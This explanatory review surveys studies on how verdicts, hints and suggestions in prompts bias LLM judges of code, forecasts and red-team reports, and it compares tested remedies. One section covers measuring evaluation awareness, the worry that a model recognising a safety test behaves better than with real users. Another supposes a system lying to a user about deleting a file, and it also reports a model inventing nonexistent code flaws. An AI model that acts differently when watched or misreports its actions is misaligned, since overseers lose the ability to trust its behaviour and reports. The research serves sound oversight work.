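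Software teams often run an automatic checker on their code and pass its results to a language model. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how such results affect eight models on 435 functions with a known security flaw and their fixed versions. The prompt said an automated security analysis had marked the function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Every function appeared with both verdicts, so the verdict carried no information. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model flagged the code after "VULNERABLE" than after "SAFE".

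| Model | Flawed functions | Fixed functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +41 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +28 | +24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9 | −11 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9 | −14 |

Two models, GPT-5.2 and Mistral, moved against the verdict. GPT-5.2 did so only when the verdict was "VULNERABLE", flagging fewer flawed functions than it did with a neutral prompt. Mistral's direction depended on the wording. When the prompt said only that the code had or hadn't passed its security checks, Mistral followed the result, and the share of flawed functions it flagged rose by 22 points.

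Shahriar and colleagues also varied who had supposedly written the code and how the prompt described the task. All eight models flagged more code when they were reminded that missed flaws can lead to a security breach than when they were told that clearing safe code avoids delays. Across all 48 combinations of model and wording, each one-point rise in detection came with a 0.994-point rise in false alarms (95% interval 0.916 to 1.073).

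When the two rates rise by the same number of points, the share of additional flags that are correct equals the share of flawed code in the collection. That share was one half in this experiment, but it would be 2% in real code where 2% of functions have a flaw, as in the chatbot example.

The slope may be close to 1 partly because the task is hard. A flawed function and its fixed version can differ by a single line. Only about half of the models' flags were right, which is about what random flagging would achieve, since half of the functions were flawed. A model that can barely tell flawed functions from fixed ones will treat them alike whatever the prompt contains. An auditor that is better at telling them apart might show a different pattern.

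GPT-5.2 also flagged some flawed code for the wrong reason. When the prompt said that a senior security engineer had written the code, the model flagged functions more readily, including nine flawed ones that it had passed under other prompts. It described the real flaw in two of them, came close in two and named a nonexistent problem in the other five.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that the false alarms reveal bias, because a closer look at clean code would find nothing. But a model that treats the tool's verdict as evidence should flag more functions, both flawed and clean, after "VULNERABLE", since the verdict raises the probability of a flaw in each. The models had no information showing that the verdicts were unrelated to the code. The invented flaws are better evidence of faulty reasoning than the false alarms are.

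A tool can also make a specific claim that the model can check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes about individual operations in pairs of similar functions. Some notes were true. The false ones described either a flawed function as having the safety check it lacked or a fixed function as lacking a check it had. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

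The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Surprisingly, false warnings raised the share of fixed functions it correctly cleared, from 67% with true notes to 79%. Its written answers suggest why. After a warning, it usually went to the line in question, found the check and dismissed the note, but after an assurance it tended to repeat the claim and move on. It disputed at least 80% of the false warnings and 28% of the false assurances.

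Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis in advance and tested seven further models. They measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- assurance shift = P("safe" after a false assurance) − P("safe" after true notes), for flawed functions
- alarm shift = P("vulnerable" after a false warning) − P("vulnerable" after true notes), for fixed functions

The average assurance shift was 0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06. The difference, calculated before rounding these averages, was 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). No false warning significantly lowered accuracy in any of the study's 11 configurations. Mentioning a specific problem can therefore make a model less likely to report it.

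Part of this success may come from a general tendency to reject warnings. When asked to check each claim by itself, deepseek-chat rejected 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could refute both kinds. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. False warnings appeared only with fixed functions, where dismissing warnings always gives the right answer.

The two studies disagree about warnings, since most of the models Shahriar and colleagues tested raised more false alarms after "VULNERABLE". The difference may arise because a bare verdict gives the model no particular line to check. The prompts also differed in that Liu and Gao told the models to reason step by step, while Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words.

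### Asking a model whether it is looking at a test

A judge may also have to decide whether a conversation was a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Developers want to measure it because a model that recognizes a safety test might behave better than it would with real users. The usual method is to show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test, which puts the hypothesis into the prompt.

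In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) built the first dedicated benchmark for testing whether models can tell they are being evaluated, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 over all transcripts and 0.95 over those in which a model worked as an agent. They picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model.

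Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, revised this method. Their collection has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, which they call deployment. A judge model reads a transcript and answers several questions about it, one at a time. Its score for the transcript is

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where K is the number of questions and v is 1 for each answer that means "evaluation" and 0 for each that means "deployment". If four answers out of five mean "evaluation", P(eval) is 0.8. Despite its name, P(eval) is a share of votes, and the judge never states a probability.

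The benchmark has 20 questions to choose from. Seventeen ask directly, in various words, whether the conversation was an evaluation, a test or a benchmark. The other three avoid those words because a judge might react to them. They ask whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone in the real world, whether the person asking seemed to already know what a good answer would be, and whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally.

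For each judge, the researchers tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the combination with the highest AUROC. None of the 20 questions was selected for all six main models. The question selected most often was used for five of them, but it worked no better than guessing for the sixth, GPT-5.4. Choosing questions separately for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 over Needham and colleagues' fixed set. With questions chosen this way, twelve judges reached AUROCs from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6).

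Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues state that the method assumes the question doesn't prime the judge, meaning that asking about an evaluation doesn't itself make "evaluation" a likelier answer. They chose the AUROC as their main measure to guard against this. Suppose a judge had a private probability for each of four transcripts, and that a question naming "evaluation" multiplied the odds by five every time:

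| Transcript | Probability of a test, no priming | Probability of a test, with priming |
|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Test B | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Real use C | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Real use D | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The average rises by 26 points, so someone who saw only the second column would think the judge much more suspicious than it was. We compute the AUROC by comparing each test with each real conversation. A scores above C and D, and B scores above D but below C. The test scores higher in three of the four comparisons, with or without priming, so the AUROC is 0.75 in both columns.

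The researchers acknowledge that this protection is incomplete because priming may affect some transcripts more than others. If the question raised D to 0.90 instead of 0.56, B would rank below both real conversations, and the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

Yes/no answers cause another problem, even when priming is uniform. If the judge answers "evaluation" whenever its probability is above one half, it gives that answer for A, B and C without priming, and for all four transcripts with it. The AUROC for that question then falls to 0.5, because identical answers can't be used to rank the transcripts. Using several questions helps, as long as they don't all push the judge's probabilities above one half at once.

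Raw values of P(eval) are hard to interpret for the same reason. Three of the strongest judges gave transcripts from a set of benchmarks an average P(eval) above 0.83. In a separate experiment with two questions, six judges gave transcripts of real use an average of about 0.5. We don't know how much of that 0.5 comes from priming rather than from transcripts that looked like tests.

A judge's answer also depends on which question it is asked. On transcripts from a coding benchmark and an office-work benchmark, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motive for the conversation. When asked where the same conversations came from, it answered "evaluation" more than 89% of the time. Both questions mention testing, so the difference can't come from the mention alone. Both answers may be sensible, because a benchmark can consist of practical tasks.

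Measuring the priming effect directly would require a question that doesn't prime, and the researchers point out that this method can't supply one. As with forecasts, a partial check would be to ask opposite questions in separate sessions, here "Was this a test?" and "Was this real use?", and see whether the "yes" rates add up to more than 100%.

### People who see the answer first

Human reviewers face a similar problem when they check a model's work, because they usually know what the model concluded. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers to two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew little about these subjects. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

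In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about them, and answered again. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Their final accuracy was 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model every time.

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. They moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. A person who knows only that the model is right 75% of the time should move by log 3, or about 1.10. By this rough standard, the participants who had read both arguments gave the model about the right weight, and the others treated it as if it were right 83% of the time. But the participants had never seen the 75% figure, and the conversations gave them further evidence, so either group could reasonably have moved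 by a different amount.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Across all questions, accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a reliable difference. Those who read both arguments also had a worse Brier score, 0.376 compared with 0.329. Confidence in the model usually helped the other group's score, because the model was usually right. The researchers had not planned the analysis that found the benefit on the model's wrong answers, but they cite a similar result from an earlier experiment with weak language models as judges.

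The second study comes closer to real checking. In it, 106 paid freelancers each judged 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened with and without the list, and in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, since participants got 73% right with it and 74% without it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's reasoning, even if that part didn't settle the question.

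Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and 73% of their answers were right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was tiny and not randomly assigned, but its results raise the possibility that seeing the model's answer lowers the scores of the best researchers and raises those of the worst.

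Another possible explanation for the confidence in wrong answers is that GPT-4 made mistakes that a web search can also lead to. People would then have found support for the wrong answer even without any bias. Randomly assigning some participants to do their research before seeing GPT-4's answer would separate the two explanations.

### Red-team reports

A red team, which tries to make an AI system misbehave, might report that in conversation 212 the system lied to a user about having deleted a file. If the developer gives a language model the report and the conversation, and asks for a summary or how serious the failure is, the prompt names the failure before the model has read the evidence. The studies above tested related cases, such as grades, error counts and code, so applying their findings to red-team reports is an inference.

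The grading model should give the red team's report some weight, because the red team has read the conversation and has some reason for calling it a lie. But it is dangerous to treat the model's agreement as independent confirmation. Suppose half of the failures in such reports are real. A model that reads only the conversations confirms 80% of the real failures and 10% of the others, so a confirmed failure is real 89% of the time. With the report in the prompt, it confirms 90% of the real failures and 40% of the others, so a confirmed failure is real only 69% of the time. The model finds more of the real failures and agrees with the red team more often when it sees the report, but its agreement is much weaker evidence that a failure is real.

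The form of a claim probably affects how a judge responds to it. A bare label such as "deceptive" resembles the "VULNERABLE" verdict, which made most models flag flawed and clean code alike. A claim that the system wrote a false sentence at a certain point is more like Liu and Gao's specific warnings, which the models often checked. By the same analogy, the riskiest sentence in a report may be a reassuring one, such as a statement that the system asked for permission before every deletion, because a model may accept it and stop looking for exceptions.

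Numbers could mislead in a similar way. If the report lists five failures but the conversations contain three, Yang's results suggest that some models would find five. A model that sees an earlier severity score could give a new score closer to it. A manager who reads the model's summary before opening the conversations is in much the same position as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who became more confident in wrong answers as they checked them.

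A direct test would need some conversations in which experts had established what went wrong and others in which nothing did. The grading model would see each conversation with a report naming the real failure, with a report naming a failure picked at random, and with no report. Without the clean conversations, a model that confirms every report would look like an excellent judge.

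## Tested ways to reduce the shift

A developer who wants a grading model to check a red-team report independently could tell it to ignore the report's conclusions, have it reason longer, change the answer format, or leave the conclusions out of the prompt. Researchers have tested all four methods, but mostly on estimates, exam questions and software faults rather than red-team reports.

### Telling the model to ignore a hint

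In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun used questions from a prediction game, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be at 1 pm on Sunday. Each prompt included a fact, here that it had been 68°F at the same time a week earlier. Some prompts also gave one person's prediction, either low (60°F) or high (76°F). For the 12 questions with such predictions, Lou and Sun then added a sentence that described the prediction as an expert's answer and asked the model to ignore it. They ran each prompt 30 times.

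Telling the model to ignore the prediction didn't reduce the shift. Without that instruction, GPT-4o's answers after the two predictions differed by 78% as much as the predictions themselves, averaged over the 12 questions. With it, they differed by 88% as much. GPT-4's figure went from 88% to 89%. Three other prompts, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, general principles or a review of the first answer, left gaps of 80 to 92%. Following a prediction is an error once the user has asked the model to ignore it. Calling the prediction an expert's answer may also have made it more persuasive.

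Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. On eight of the 12 questions, its answer came close to the one it gave without any prediction, for example 68.5 instead of 68. On the other four, both predictions shifted the answer in the same direction, and it stayed far from the original, for example 22 instead of 16. GPT-4 seems to have answered roughly midway between the two predictions. The remedy therefore needs predictions on either side of the model's original answer, and choosing them requires knowing that answer, which could be used directly instead.

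GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and some newer ones do respond to such instructions. Jhang described 90 everyday situations, told each model what had happened next, and asked what probability it would have given that outcome beforehand. When told to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities than in runs where they hadn't learned the outcome. For Gemini, the average difference was 2 points at low effort and 4 at high effort.

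Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's probabilities by 3.9 points and high-effort Gemini's by 0.9. Gemini's answers were still about 3 points too low without it, so most of that error probably came from the way the question asked the model to look back. An instruction to ignore something takes almost no effort to add, but developers should check whether it overcorrects as well as whether it fails.

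### Warnings and worked examples

Schmidgall and colleagues tested three additions to their exam questions that contained misleading sentences. The first was a warning matched to the misleading sentence. If that sentence said the patient was convinced of a diagnosis, for instance, the warning said that patients' internet research can be misleading. The second was a worked example, labelled as a mistake, in which someone had followed a wrong suggestion. The third was the same example plus one in which someone had answered correctly despite a wrong suggestion.

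The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the prompt contained a misleading sentence, averaged over all seven sentences. The worked examples are compared with prompts that also contained examples but no suggestions.

| Model | No remedy | Warning | One bad example | One bad and one good example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
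| GPT-3.5 | 18.6 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.0 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 19.0 |

The two examples almost removed GPT-4's loss of accuracy but increased Mixtral's by half. When the prompt included the sentence about most colleagues' opinions, GPT-4's accuracy was 62.5%. It rose to 68.7% with the warning, 73.7% with one example and 74.5% with two. A single example also raised GPT-4's score on ordinary questions from 72.7% to 76.3%, so part of the gain from examples was unrelated to suggestions.

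Because every suggestion in the benchmark is wrong, the examples may also have taught models to avoid any suggested option. The researchers don't report how the warnings affected questions without a suggestion.

A warning adds only a sentence or two to each prompt, while the examples add one or two complete exam questions. The examples can also trigger safety filters, and PaLM 2's filters blocked 94% of the prompts with one example and more than 99% of those with two. These remedies may matter less for newer models, since o4-mini lost only 1.9 points without them.

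General warnings did little to improve forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using the same 100 questions. Compared with a plain request for a probability, a warning about anchoring changed the Brier score by 0.001, a warning about overconfidence by less than 0.001, and one about round numbers by 0.011. None of these differences was reliable. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030, which is substantial given that the models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23.

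The forecasts under the "Bayesian" prompt were 20 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 13 for the plain request. If the extra steps made the models more decisive without giving them new information, we would expect the score to get worse. The warning about anchoring had the opposite effect, moving the average forecast to within 12 points of 50%. The questions contained no planted anchor, so the experiment did not test whether the warning protects forecasts from one. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added the early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, but still found no reliable improvement.

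### Reasoning for longer

Huang and colleagues compared several remedies in two small models, using SynAnchors, the dataset of 100 anchoring questions. A two-phase procedure worked best. The model first set out its own standard for judging the question, then used that standard to answer it. The table shows the percentage of questions with a clear anchoring effect.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
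|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge about the topic | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Two-phase reasoning | 24.7% | 40.8% |

After a comparison question, two-phase reasoning lowered the share from 38% to 19% for Llama and from 43% to 35% for Qwen. But after an irrelevant number, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. The measure for irrelevant numbers counts a change in either direction, so reasoning that brought an estimate closer to the truth could have counted as anchoring, unless the researchers also used the two-phase procedure for the answers without a number.

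The large reasoning models in the same study were less anchored than the small models, but they still showed the effect on 22 to 25% of questions. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested six biases and found that the reasoning version of a model family was never less biased than the non-reasoning version. Asking the model to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions tested, but the average reduction wasn't statistically significant, and anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3.

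Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor more often in its written reasoning on questions where the anchor affected its answer. Restating an anchor may strengthen its effect, but this correlation doesn't show that it does. When a model has little information about a question, it may both mention the anchor more and rely on it more.

Two-phase reasoning adds a step and lengthens the reply, while restating the anchor adds about a sentence. More reasoning seems most useful when it brings in information other than the suggested number. It is less likely to help if it goes over the same few facts.

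### Asking for several estimates

People sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang tested a similar idea by asking models for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely the model thought it was to be right. In one example, the prompt described a man who spends his weekends hiking and watching birds, and asked how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave these estimates:

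| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.9%. An ordinary average is 2.3%, and a direct request for one number produced 2%.

Jhang then compared four answer formats in Qwen3-8B and three other models without a reasoning mode. In some problems, the model updated a probability after seeing new evidence. In others, it combined the success rates of two groups, or the equivalent failure rates, to find an overall chance of success. Jhang could calculate the correct answer to every problem, so the table shows how far the models' answers were from the correct ones, in percentage points. Its last column shows how much the answers changed when the prompt stated failures instead of successes.

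| Format | Error, new evidence | Error, two groups | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking the models for weights raised the three figures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang averaged the same five estimates with and without their weights, the figures differed by less than 0.07 points. The harm therefore came from asking for weights, which changed the estimates the models wrote.

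Step-by-step arithmetic did best, but only on problems that supplied every figure the model needed.

Asking models for five weighted estimates had mixed effects on how much a mention shifted their answers. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average anchoring index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. In another test, Jhang told models that an outcome had occurred and then asked for its probability, which should have been 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and reduced Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points.

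Jhang also tried to stop models from copying percentages from the prompt by asking for answers on a scale from 0 to 13. The share of replies that repeated a number from the prompt fell from 31% to 1%, but the average error rose by 6.8 points. After Jhang converted the answers back to percentages, they matched the prompt's numbers about as often as before, so the new scale may only have hidden the copying.

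### Asking about all the options together

Jhang used problems with three options, exactly one of them correct, and compared asking about all three options in one request with asking about each in a separate request. The study used the same four models and the weighted five-estimate format.

| Request | Error after rescaling to 100% | Most likely option identified |
|---|---|---|
| Together, with an instruction to total 100% | 8.67 | 77.7% |
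| Together, without that instruction | 7.40 | 81.6% |
| Separately | 6.96 | 80.1% |

Dropping the instruction about the total lowered the error by 1.27 points (95% interval 0.33 to 2.35). Using separate requests lowered it by another 0.44 points, which could easily be due to chance, and needed three times as many calls. None of the differences in the last column was reliable. On this evidence, it is reasonable to ask about all the options at once without constraining the total, then rescale the answers.

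The separate answers added up to 100.3% on average, so these models did not generally inflate whichever option the question named. Rescaling each set of answers to total 100% still reduced their error from 8.44 to 6.96 points, so some totals must have been too high and others too low.

Newer models also gave more consistent answers when related statements appeared together. Jhang asked for the probabilities of statements such as "Tomasz drives a long-haul truck" and of longer ones that add a detail, such as that he also belongs to a birdwatching club. The longer statement can't be more likely than the shorter one. Putting both in one request lowered the longer statement's probability relative to the shorter one's by 2.3 to 3.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b's forecasts were almost coherent when it received all the linked questions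 at once. Neither result shows that the probabilities became more accurate.

### Leaving the suggestion out

The remedies described so far leave the suggestion in the prompt. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates faults in driverless mining trucks and withholds the suggestion from most of its models. The person who reports a fault often adds a guess about its cause. A model rewrites the report as a neutral description of the symptoms and stores the guess separately. Several copies of the model then investigate the neutral description, each using a different method. Another copy receives the guess and must look for evidence both for and against it. The system merges their explanations and ranks an explanation higher if several copies reached it.

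In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. Its software searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so going too fast had switched the search off. The person who reported the incident had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. A single model that saw the original report proposed three explanations, all based on the speed control. In the larger system, a copy of the model that hadn't seen the person's guess found the real fault.

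That copy succeeded partly because the neutral description still mentioned the excess speed; the rewrite had removed only the claim about what caused the fault. This kind of rewrite could also leave in a guess phrased as an observation, such as "the speed control failed".

The researchers compared the system with the single model on 12 past incidents. The system named the faulty file in one of its top three explanations in 10 cases, compared with eight for the single model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the guess, because the system also used more copies of the model and different instructions, and it cost about nine times as much, with a median of $8.69 per incident compared with $0.94. A proper test would run the same system with the guess left in the shared description. Only six of the 12 reports contained a guess, and the ramp incident was the only clear case in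 which one misled the single model.

Hiding the guess adds only one run of the model, so most of the extra computation comes from the rest of the system. In another incident, only the copy that received the guess found an explanation that both human experts rated as fully correct, so discarding the guess would have lost that explanation. The ranking rule can also place a correct explanation too low. In the ramp incident, the correct explanation came third because only one copy had found it.

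*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) gives more direct evidence that hiding a cue helps. Christian and Mazor took disputes between a user and another person and replaced "my side" and "their side" with random labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". They then showed each of two models the answers that a copy of it had given to these neutral versions. One model followed those answers in 85% of cases and the other in 79%. The models' bias towards the user shrank much more than it did with ordinary instructions, but it didn't disappear.

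The remaining bias arose when a model received the neutral answer and departed from it. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes favoured the user knowingly. A developer can avoid this problem by using the neutral answer directly, because a model that isn't told which side is the user's can't favour that side for being the user's. The developer has to set this up, since the models rarely queried a copy of themselves on their own initiative and often gave it too little information when they did.

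### A procedure for asking

These results suggest a procedure for someone who wants a probability from a model and already suspects one answer, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Describe what happened without the suspicion. A driver should keep the smell of petrol and remove "so it's probably the fuel line". Christian and Mazor tested hiding a cue in disputes. For diagnoses, the benefit is an inference, because Seegers and colleagues didn't measure it separately.
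2. Ask an open question several times, in new conversations, and write down every cause the model suggests. This step is inferred. *ROUNDS* also asks for a diagnosis first, and allows the model to abstain if the information doesn't point to a single answer, but only to measure a suggestion's effect.
3. List all the causes in one request, have the model reason first, and ask for one probability for each. Rescale the answers if they don't total 100%. Jhang tested listing and rescaling for three options that covered every possibility, but with five weighted estimates per option. Using single numbers and adding "something else" for causes that nobody has thought of are inferences.
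4. If the prompt has to name a suspect, repeat it with each of the other causes in that position. Researchers use such swaps to measure a shift. Using them to correct one is an inference.
5. Report the range of answers along with the average. This is also inferred. The five estimates in a single reply are no substitute, because the model writes each one after seeing the others.

In the earlier car example, the battery, the starter motor and the fuel line had underlying probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and naming a cause doubled its odds. The swapped prompts would give:

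| Cause named in the prompt | Battery | Starter motor | Fuel line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Starter motor | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Fuel line | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The averages are within 1.5 percentage points of the underlying probabilities. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescaling would recover the underlying values exactly if naming has the same effect on every cause. The driver could then report a probability of about 0.6 for the battery, with a range of 0.46 to 0.75 depending on which cause the prompt named. That range measures only how sensitive the answer is to the naming. The true probability could lie outside it if all three prompts share some other error.

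If the suspicion comes from someone with relevant knowledge, the driver can add it back at the end as evidence. Suppose a mechanic has looked at the car and is twice as likely to suspect the battery when it is at fault as when it isn't. The odds that the battery is at fault then rise from 1.5 to 3, and the probability from 0.60 to 0.75. This step is also inferred, but it lets others see how much of the answer depends on the mechanic.

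The procedure takes 20 requests instead of one, with five runs of the open question and five of each swapped prompt. That is a small effort when a driverless truck has failed, but too much trouble for most everyday questions. For those, someone could leave out the suspicion and ask about all the likely causes together.
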